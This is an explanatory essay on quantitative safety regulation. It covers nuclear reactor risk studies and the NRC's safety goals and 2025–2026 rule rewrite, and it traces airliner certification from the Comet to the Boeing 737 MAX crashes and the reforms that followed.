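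The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, higher than many engineers had assumed. It also found that most meltdowns would kill few people, because the containment would usually hold back much of the radioactive material or the weather would be favourable. The main dangers were small leaks, routine equipment failures and human mistakes, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of the largest pipe.

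In the worst case Rasmussen's team considered, 3,300 people would die promptly and 45,000 would get radiation sickness, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*. WASH-740 had estimated almost the same death toll for a much smaller reactor. Unlike the earlier report, Rasmussen's team also estimated the probability of such an accident, at about 1 in a billion per reactor per year.

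The public mostly heard about a comparison in the summary, where the NRC reported that non-nuclear events, such as fires and dam failures, were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. According to a footnote, the comparison counts only deaths soon after an accident. This leaves out most of the harm, because the team's worst case also included about 1,500 extra cancer deaths a year for some 30 years, in total over ten times the prompt deaths. Dam failures don't cause delayed deaths like these, so counting only early deaths favoured reactors.

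Critics also disputed the numbers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has argued for decades that such studies assume a plant matches its design. A fault tree that assumes a pump was built perfectly is no guide to how a wrongly installed one will perform. The group's *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2019) counts safety problems that plant owners reported to the NRC and that came from errors in design, construction and installation.

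The NRC asked an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But it also found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in their results, and that the study's summary misrepresented the rest of the study. Lewis's group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable.

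### What happened at Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Over the next few hours, about half of the core melted.

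The containment held, and the NRC estimates that the two million people living nearest received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a tenth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Most studies since have found no measurable effect on their health. WASH-740 was right that a severe accident could happen, but this one came nowhere near its worst case, in part because that case assumed the containment would fail.

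The evidence on Rasmussen's study is mixed. American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. At the study's estimate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one by then was about 2%, which suggests that the estimate was too low. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, under John Kemeny, judged the study more favourably. It pointed out that the study had treated small leaks as fairly common, and that on the study's own figures an accident like this one should have been expected within 400 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team had identified the right kind of accident, but regulators and plant owners had made little use of the finding.

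They had also missed a more direct warning. In September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same type of valve had stuck open and the operators had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so no harm followed. Nobody made sure operators elsewhere knew about the incident.

One accident is too few to show whether the meltdown rate is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. The United States has had a single meltdown in a large power reactor in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000. The world has had five such meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. This gives a rate of 1 in 4,000, though Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed, and a single tsunami caused all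 three Fukushima meltdowns.

### The 1986 safety goals

If meltdowns were possible, regulators needed to say how rare they had to be. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Policy*, the action plan that the agency adopted after Three Mile Island called for it to set out its approach to acceptable risk and to the trade-off between safety and cost, with quantitative goals if possible. The NRC tried out a version of this policy in 1983 and adopted a final statement in August 1986.

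The statement has two numerical goals. Within a mile of a plant, the average person's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. In the 1980s about 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the goals work out as:

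Accidents: 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year

Cancer: 0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in a million per year

A nuclear plant should therefore add almost nothing to the risk of death for people living nearby. Aviation authorities also set numerical targets, but for failures of the aircraft, whereas the NRC started from the risk to individual people.

Nobody can measure a risk of 5 in 10 million, and calculating it requires assumptions about weather and evacuation. The NRC's staff therefore adopted simpler targets that they could check at earlier stages of an accident: at most 1 case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, and at most 1 large early release per 100,000 reactor-years. The second target meets the prompt-death goal as long as such a release would kill at most 5% of the people within a mile, because 5% of 1 in 100,000 is 5 in 10 million.

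A 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year is remote for a single plant, but across the present US fleet of about 94 reactors it comes to 94 × 1/10,000 = 0.0094 a year, or one accident every 106 years on average. If every reactor exactly met the target, the country would have a 61% chance of at least one core-damage accident in a century and a 31% chance in 40 years. A large early release would happen about once in a thousand years. The targets therefore permit accidents like Three Mile Island, provided they are rare.

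A plant that misses one of these goals does not automatically lose its licence. The goals limit each individual's risk but not the number of people an accident could kill, so the same goals apply beside a city and in a desert. They also don't count evacuated towns or contaminated land. The Fukushima accident caused no prompt radiation deaths, so it hardly counts under the first goal, yet more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

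### Did safety requirements halt American nuclear construction?

Many supporters of nuclear power believe that the NRC, by guarding against very small risks, stopped the technology without banning it. President Trump adopted this view in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025). He wrote that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, while only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. He blamed slow reviews, hourly fees and an agency that tried to protect people from the most remote risks while ignoring the consequences of its caution.

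The figures show that construction stopped, but they don't establish why. American utilities ordered a record number of reactors in 1973. Orders then collapsed, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. The collapse came before Three Mile Island, and the NRC opened only in January 1975. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock and less than half as fast afterwards, so utilities had more plants on order than they needed, and they cancelled many coal plants too.

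Construction costs had also started to rise before the Three Mile Island accident. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, in 2010 dollars. For reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, costs rose from $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity to about $1,800–2,500. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost between $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt.

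Regulation may still have contributed to that early rise, because the AEC was also adding rules. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found in 1981 that the real cost of building reactors had risen by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal plants, which also faced new pollution rules. He attributed most of the nuclear increase to regulators' efforts to keep the total danger from growing along with the number of reactors. This goal is reasonable because, as the fleet calculation above shows, if the number of reactors doubles, the accident rate per reactor must halve to keep the total danger the same.

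*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and the supervision of workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules, and workers at recent sites were as little as a thirteenth as productive as the industry had expected. Regulation did cause some of the soft costs, since inspections and paperwork take up supervisors' time and a rule that changes during construction means redoing finished work. The study therefore shows that rules were not the whole cause, but it cannot set a firm upper limit on their share.

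Interest rates make the causes even harder to separate. If a company spreads its construction spending evenly and pays interest until the plant opens, stretching construction from five years to ten raises the total bill by 32% at 10% interest, but by only 8% at 3%. American builders in about 1980 had both long delays and very high interest rates. Since each made the other more expensive, it makes little sense to attribute their combined cost to one or the other.

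Comparing countries helps somewhat to explain construction costs. In France, one state-owned utility built standard designs in long series and faced far less litigation than American companies did. France's national audit office reported in 2012 that construction costs had nevertheless almost doubled, from about €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, which opened in the late 1970s, to €2,060 at Chooz, which opened around 2000. So costs can rise without American regulators, though the French increase was much less steep than the American one. In South Korea, which also used standard designs and kept the same teams building them, Lovering and colleagues found that costs fell slowly over nearly four decades.

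The Korean result is encouraging, but it relies on industry data that critics of the paper said nobody had audited. Korean regulators also discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. Some of Korea's low costs may have come from skipping checks that other countries paid for.

The last American attempt to revive nuclear construction is the strongest evidence that licensing is not the only obstacle to building reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but their owners began building only four because cheap natural gas and flat electricity demand made the rest unattractive. In South Carolina, the owners of two abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The other two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. The builders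 had started with an unfinished design and inexperienced suppliers, and the reactor maker, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction. The NRC's review had taken about four years, so an 18-month review would have saved two and a half years on a project that took about fifteen.

Safety requirements made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, especially those that were partly built in 1979. The requirements contributed to the halt, but weak demand, expensive borrowing and poor management could have ended most of the orders without them. The term "de facto halt" therefore fits the United States only if it allows for several causes.

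### The rewrite of the rules since 2025

Trump's order required the NRC to revise all of its regulations, with final rules due by 23 November 2026. The NRC must decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing reactors running within a year. The order also directed it to strictly limit when it can require design changes after construction has begun, to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks", and to reconsider how it regulates low doses of radiation. Given how much changes during construction cost at Vogtle and in the 1980s, limiting them may well save more money than the 18-month deadline.

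The rewrite has missed its deadline. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in September that the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). It covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. The NRC had published most of its proposals by early September, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. One of them, on reactor licensing, is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

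The first major change to the reactor rules became final in October. It lets companies support a licence application with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already tested, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor. A second rule speeds up hearings for people who contest a licence, and most cases are to end in about a year, Newsroom America reported on 30 October.

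In November the NRC announced a third, which narrows the work of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel designs and other significant safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). This keeps the committee's most useful work, because analysts are most likely to have omitted a branch from an event tree when the design is new. It also removes the second opinion on plants that look familiar but have, say, an unusual site.

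The most heated argument is about radiation. The NRC's current rules are based on the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is completely safe. The model leads to the rule that exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even below the legal limits. In July the NRC proposed to drop ALARA, keep the main limits, and require stronger precautions as a worker's dose approaches them. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that Nieh said this removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. Justin Friedman, a nuclear consultant, told her that ALARA had made regulation a "moving target".

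There is also a practical argument for the change. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a small dose. The clothing slows the worker down and may cause heat stress more harmful than the radiation. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied, in effect, that this is a reason to apply ALARA properly, since the word "reasonably" already allows such trade-offs. He would rather improve the rule than abolish it.

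Higley is concerned about the dose limit that remains once ALARA is removed. American workers may receive up to 5,000 millirem a year, while the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends limiting the average to 2,000. In practice workers have received much less than either, partly because of ALARA. The linear model implies a fatal cancer risk of about 5% per 100,000 millirem, or about 1 in 400 for a year at the American limit and 1 in 1,000 for a year at the international one. The NRC expects doses to stay low anyway, because working in highly radioactive areas is slow and expensive. If the NRC is right, removing ALARA will change little for workers and save the industry little money.

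The NRC would raise one emissions standard for the public from 10 to 25 millirem a year, calculated for an imaginary person living at the plant's boundary. By the same arithmetic, that person's yearly risk of fatal cancer would rise from about 5 to 12 in a million. Both risks exceed the 1986 cancer goal of 2 in a million, but that goal applies to the average risk for everyone within ten miles. Real neighbours live further away and receive far smaller doses.

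All of these risk estimates depend on the linear model, which Trump's order rejects as lacking a sound scientific basis. Jack Devanney, a pro-nuclear engineer, calls the model biological nonsense because it ignores the body's ability to repair DNA, but in *Trump's NRC Executive Order* he also finds most of the order too vague to mean anything. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate Requirements That Nuclear Energy Permitting Meet Global Standards for Nuclear Regulation* defends the model as an international consensus based on long-term studies. One of the largest such studies, published in the *BMJ* in 2023, followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that deaths from solid cancers increased with dose, including at fairly low doses. This is evidence against a high threshold, but it cannot show what 10 millirem does, because an effect that small could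 not be detected among ordinary cancers.

A regulator that abandoned the linear model would also calculate fewer cancers from any given accident, so the same reactor would come closer to meeting the 1986 goals without any physical changes.

Other critics worry about who controls the rewrite and how large it is. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the White House has compromised the NRC's independence by requiring it to submit its rules for approval. Nieh rejects this and told Murphy that the NRC will not approve an unsafe reactor, however long the decision takes. Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the committees that fund the agency, asked in a letter of 18 September published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) whether anyone had assessed the combined effect of so many changes. They also asked what evidence would lead the NRC to restore a requirement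 it had removed.

The government's larger aim is to expand nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. That would take about 376 reactors of today's average size. If each only just met the target of 1 in 10,000, core damage would occur about once every 27 years instead of once a century. A thousand small reactors with the same rate would have core damage about once a decade, although each contains less radioactive material. New designs are meant to be much safer. Westinghouse estimates the chance of core damage in the model it built at Vogtle at less than one in a million a year. If that is correct, even a fleet four times as large would be much safer than the present one. But the estimate comes from a probabilistic risk assessment, and the two reactors at Vogtle have been running for only a few years.

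## Airliners: certification targets and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators had hundreds of accidents to learn from, whereas nuclear regulators had few. Aeroplanes killed people in public from the beginning, but the industry kept growing, and governments wrote rules to address the causes of crashes. Since the 1960s regulators have also set limits on how often an airliner's systems may fail. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified as meeting those limits, but two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

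### Early crashes and the first federal rules

The US Post Office began flying mail in May 1918, in open biplanes with few instruments. More than 30 of its pilots died before it handed the last routes to private companies in 1927. The service continued despite the deaths, but they led to a dispute over who should decide when flying was too dangerous. In July 1919 the Post Office dismissed two pilots who had refused to take off in fog, and the others went on strike. Officials in Washington then agreed to leave the decision to managers at the airfields.

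Many leaders of the young industry wanted federal regulation because they thought aviation would never make money while the public considered it reckless. In May 1926, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying that aircraft were fit to fly, writing traffic rules and publishing the causes of crashes. American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 170,000 in 1929, even though they still crashed about once every million miles.

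The safety requirement in the earlier worked example only cost the developer money, but safety requirements for airliners also brought in customers. Passengers, insurers and lenders could not judge an aircraft for themselves, so a government certificate had value for an honest manufacturer.

### The Comet

Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and all 35 people aboard died. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets. Nobody knew the cause, so engineers made dozens of changes to cover every cause they could think of, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The British government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

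Engineers at Farnborough put a Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst from a crack at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 3,057 flights. The cause was fatigue, in which repeated loads weaken metal although no single load is large enough to break it. The two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights.

De Havilland knew about fatigue and had tested for it. A section of Comet cabin survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure in these tests. But the company had earlier pumped the same section up to twice its normal pressure to prove its strength. That overload stretched the metal where the stress was highest and made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins of the Comets that carried passengers, so the test overstated how long those cabins would last.

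Regulators responded with structural requirements. From 1956, American rules let manufacturers either show by testing that a part would outlast its service life or design the structure so that the aircraft would survive if any one main part broke. In 1978, a year after an old Boeing 707 lost part of its tail, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring manufacturers to assume that cracks would form, calculate how fast they would grow, and schedule inspections to find them in time.

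The Comet disasters did not deter other companies from building jets. Boeing flew the prototype of its 707 in July 1954, while the Comet was still grounded. De Havilland's redesigned Comet returned in October 1958, a few weeks before the larger 707 entered service, but never regained its lead.

### One failure in a billion hours

As airliners came to depend on more systems, such as automatic landing and powered controls, regulators needed a way to decide how reliable each one had to be. British officials worked out an answer in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the reasoning. Severe accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, and officials roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. A new design should do better than that, so all its system failures together should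 cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

Nobody could check this total without analysing every system on the aircraft at once. The officials therefore assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

European guidance on the same rule, *AMJ 25.1309*, says regulators chose the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since. The EU's regulator plans to apply the same one-in-a-billion limit to air taxis that carry passengers over cities, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

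Less serious failures may happen more often. The FAA's current guidance matches them like this:

| Class of failure | Effect | Most it may happen, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few people may die | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

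Certification also requires that no single fault, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic failure. This rule is older than the numerical targets and in some ways more useful, because an engineer can check it without knowing any failure rates.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no test programme could confirm the limit directly. The limit is less strict than it sounds. The world's airliners fly very roughly 80 million hours a year. If they all only just met the combined target of 1 in 10 million per flight hour, system failures would destroy about eight airliners a year. The real number is far lower, and the FAA stresses that its figures are aids to engineering judgment, not goals for the accident rate.

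### Where the method is weak

Manufacturers reach one in a billion by multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts, so the estimate can be far too low if a single cause can disable several parts at once, as it can in a nuclear plant. If two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and 1% of those failures disable both, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times more often than the limit allows.

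In 1989 a disc in the tail engine of a DC-10 burst, and the fragments disabled all three of the separate hydraulic systems that moved the plane's control surfaces. The plane crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 people died. The FAA then reviewed how well other airliners protected their controls from engine fragments. Documents published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) show that in 1997 the FAA found a similar weakness in an earlier model of the 737, whose single loop of rudder cable ran through the area that fragments could hit. The FAA accepted the design because it was a modification of an older aircraft, but warned Boeing that new engines would reopen the question. The MAX had new engines, and in 2015 the FAA told Boeing that the company had still not shown that the rudder design minimized the danger. The FAA later certified the aircraft without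 a redesign of the cable.

A manufacturer that modifies an existing model can follow many of the requirements that applied when the model was first approved instead of newer ones, and the 737 dates from 1967. These exemptions are reasonable in moderation, because a small improvement to an old aircraft is better than none. But they give manufacturers a reason to keep modifying an old design when a new one would be safer.

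Crew error is harder to analyse than mechanical failure, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign it a probability. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response is not too demanding, the analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly, which in effect sets the probability of crew error to zero. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that the available methods for judging human error were unsatisfactory.

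The manufacturer proposes a severity class for each failure. Moving a failure from catastrophic to major raises its permitted rate 10,000-fold and removes the requirement that no single fault can cause it. The FAA reviews these classifications, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees because it has too few engineers to do it all.

### How the 737 MAX passed

Boeing built the MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

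*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, describes the software. It pushed the nose down when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and either of the aircraft's two angle sensors gave too high a reading. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading was still too high five seconds later, the software pushed the nose down again.

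Boeing classed a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure. It assumed that pilots would notice the movement, pull back on the controls, and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with switching off the electric motor. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Because Boeing counted on the pilots, it could classify the failure as only "major", which allowed the MCAS software to depend on one sensor. That left the pilots as the only protection against a faulty sensor. A Boeing official told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that the software and a trained pilot were both "part of the system". But most pilots had not known the software existed. Boeing had asked the FAA in March 2016 to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed, according to the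 House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote this highly critical account, but they based it on hundreds of thousands of pages of internal records.

In the same month, Boeing extended the software to low speeds, where it had to move the stabiliser much further. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing kept the classification without redoing its analysis of combined failures. Courthouse News, citing a government inspector's findings, reported that FAA staff who took part in flight tests heard about the change, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not.

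A more basic flaw in the simulator tests was that Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the broken sensor that would set it off. A broken sensor also makes the control column shake, which signals a stall, and triggers warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem to deal with instead of the several a real crew would face at once. Even so, one of Boeing's pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 test and called the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react in about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test.

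On 28 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia read about 20 degrees too high. The crew, with a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, countered the software's nose-down commands until the captain switched off the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew corrected it each time until the last few, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

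The sensors may well have been reliable enough for the class Boeing chose. By March 2019 the MAX fleet had made about half a million flights, probably totaling around a million hours, and two aircraft had suffered this fault. That is about one fault per 500,000 hours, a fifth of the rate allowed for a major failure. Boeing's serious mistake concerned what happened after the sensor failed.

### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

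On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the possible signs of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to switch off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. The FAA deleted a reference to MCAS from an early draft.

On 3 December, FAA engineers estimated the risk of further MAX crashes if pilots had the directive but Boeing never fixed the software. They assumed a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft, with a 30-year life, and that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that a proper response meant reacting within 10 seconds. The engineers projected about 15 more fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths, or one crash every two years.

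If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly 432 million hours in its lifetime. A catastrophic failure at the rate certification permits would cause 0.43 crashes in that time, so the FAA's estimate was about 35 times the limit.

The FAA nevertheless let the MAX keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes. Officials expected a permanent fix by July 2019, so they were deciding about seven months of flying, not 30 years. Spread evenly, 15 crashes in 4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years is one per 9,600. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months come to 233 aircraft-years:

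233 ÷ 9,600 = 2.4% chance of another crash before the fix

At about 190 deaths per crash, that is roughly five expected deaths. US transport officials value preventing a death at about $10 million, so the expected harm was about $50 million. Leasing 400 similar aircraft for seven months at $300,000 a month each would have cost $840 million. On these rough figures, a regulator weighing costs against benefits could have defended leaving the aircraft in service.

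The case for keeping the fleet flying depended entirely on the assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail. Two crews had already faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of at least one crash between them was only 2%. If half of all crews would fail, the same calculation gives 1.2 expected crashes and over 200 deaths before the fix, and grounding the fleet would cost much less than flying it. Those two crews had not seen the FAA's directive, but the FAA had no test showing that the directive cut the failure rate fiftyfold.

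Officials gave several explanations for their decision. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, told Congress that the agency had thought the directive was enough, Aerospace America reported. He also testified that the root cause was unknown at the time, but later wrote that the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, said that airliners rely on pilots in many other situations. He was not familiar with the details of the estimate. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

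Canada's regulator was less confident. It adopted the FAA's directive and also required new procedures and extra crew training. No other country did so at the time, according to Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2020).

### March 2019

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. A sensor on one side had suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the one on the other side. The flight recorder suggests that this crew switched off the stabiliser motor, so they appear to have done much of what the FAA had advised. By then the aircraft was badly out of balance, and they had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. They seem to have switched the motor back on about half a minute before the crash, and the software pushed the nose down again.

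China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days, but the FAA did not. On 11 March it told other regulators that it had no data to justify action, and its acting head, Dan Elwell, said the same on the evening of 12 March. The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths, and reported that a part found at the crash site proved the flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

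The other regulators had no better evidence than the FAA, and some had less. Two new airliners of the same type had crashed soon after take-off, and nobody could show that the causes were unrelated. The other regulators acted differently because they wanted proof that the aircraft was safe, while the FAA waited for evidence of danger. Waiting for more data would have been sensible after a single unexplained crash, but the FAA's own engineers had already predicted more crashes from a known fault.

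The grounding was a conditional pause that lasted 20 months in the United States. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that investigators identified seven safety issues and that Boeing submitted new software that used two flight control computers at once. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots must train on it in a simulator. The review also found faults unrelated to the crashes, including wire bundles that ran too close together in about 12 places. Boeing asked to leave the wires as they were, but the FAA refused.

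Boeing put the direct cost of the grounding at over $20 billion. Airlines have since taken delivery of well over a thousand more.

### Requirements added since 2020

Officials and legislators disagreed about what the crashes showed about certification. Dickson told Congress in December 2019 that the system "is not broken" (Kerley, Kaji and Vann, 2019, *FAA chief tells lawmakers aircraft certification system 'is not broken'*). A draft FAA review had found that MCAS broke no rules. The committee's staff considered that the most worrying finding of all, because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. They had the better argument, because stricter enforcement might have been enough if Boeing had broken the rules, but the rules themselves allowed manufacturers to assume the pilot response that failed.

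Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and must document how quickly they expect pilots to react when such systems fail. The FAA approves the individual Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and the company may not pressure them. The Act also provides for panels of independent experts to review new designs. According to a Union College library guide, their tasks include finding new features whose failure would be catastrophic and checking whether similar systems have caused trouble on other aircraft. The FAA used such panels for the MAX and for Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X.

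In August 2024 the FAA revised its main rule on system failures. Under the new guidance, manufacturers should verify, with pilots and specialists in human behaviour, that crews will notice a warning and can respond in time. If a crew might not, the manufacturer should consider the consequences and change the system or the task. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), which applied when Boeing designed the MAX, already told manufacturers to assume that any single part could fail. The new version is much clearer about how crews respond, but it still does not call for a probability of human error, and manufacturers need not follow it if they can show compliance in another way.

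Congress relaxed one of the 2020 requirements when it became expensive. Under the Act, the FAA could not certify airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, which the 737 lacks. Boeing had won an exception for the MAX years earlier, arguing that more than 75,000 pilots knew the old warnings and that two different systems would confuse those who flew both old and new 737s. The argument has some merit, since unfamiliar warnings can slow a pilot down, but confusing warnings had contributed to both crashes. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for the last two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and instead required other improvements to the sensors and stall warning. Airlines must fit these to older MAXs within three years of the FAA certifying the MAX 10, which it had not done by the end of 2025.

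A rule that the FAA issued in 2024 also requires manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and tracking hazards. Manufacturers have until 2027 to put these systems fully into practice. This is a process requirement, with the weaknesses described earlier. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new MAX over Oregon because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA responded by capping production at 38 aircraft a month.

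By 2025 the FAA had regained some trust in Boeing. It gave the company a three-year renewal of its authority to carry out certification work, let it resume issuing safety certificates for some individual aircraft in September, and raised the 737 MAX production cap to 42 a month in October. New models were still running years late. Boeing planned to deliver the first 777X in 2020 and now expects to do so in 2027. Closer scrutiny caused part of the delay, but so did faults that regulators would have been wrong to overlook, such as cracked engine mounts.

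### How much safer flying became, and why

In 1959 American jets had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures. Ten years later they had fewer than two. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of MIT calculated the worldwide risk to passengers since then in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024):

| Period | Passenger's risk of death per flight |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
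| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The last figure includes both MAX crashes. Individual years still vary widely. In 2025 a collision over Washington killed 67 people and an Air India crash killed 260.

The risk in the last period was 97% lower than in the first. The one-in-a-billion target can directly explain only a small part of that fall. It was derived by assuming that system failures caused a tenth of severe accidents, so eliminating all of those accidents would still have left nine-tenths of the risk. The risk also fell fastest in the 1960s, before the FAA had adopted the target, as engines became more reliable and airlines and pilots gained experience with jets.

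Certification cannot explain why flying is riskier in some countries than in others either. Barnett and Reig Torres found that in 2018–2022 the risk per flight was more than 30 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same models, with the same certificates, so the difference must come mostly from training, maintenance, airports, air traffic control and how well governments supervise their airlines. Governments regulate some of these factors too, but through rules for operations rather than aircraft design.

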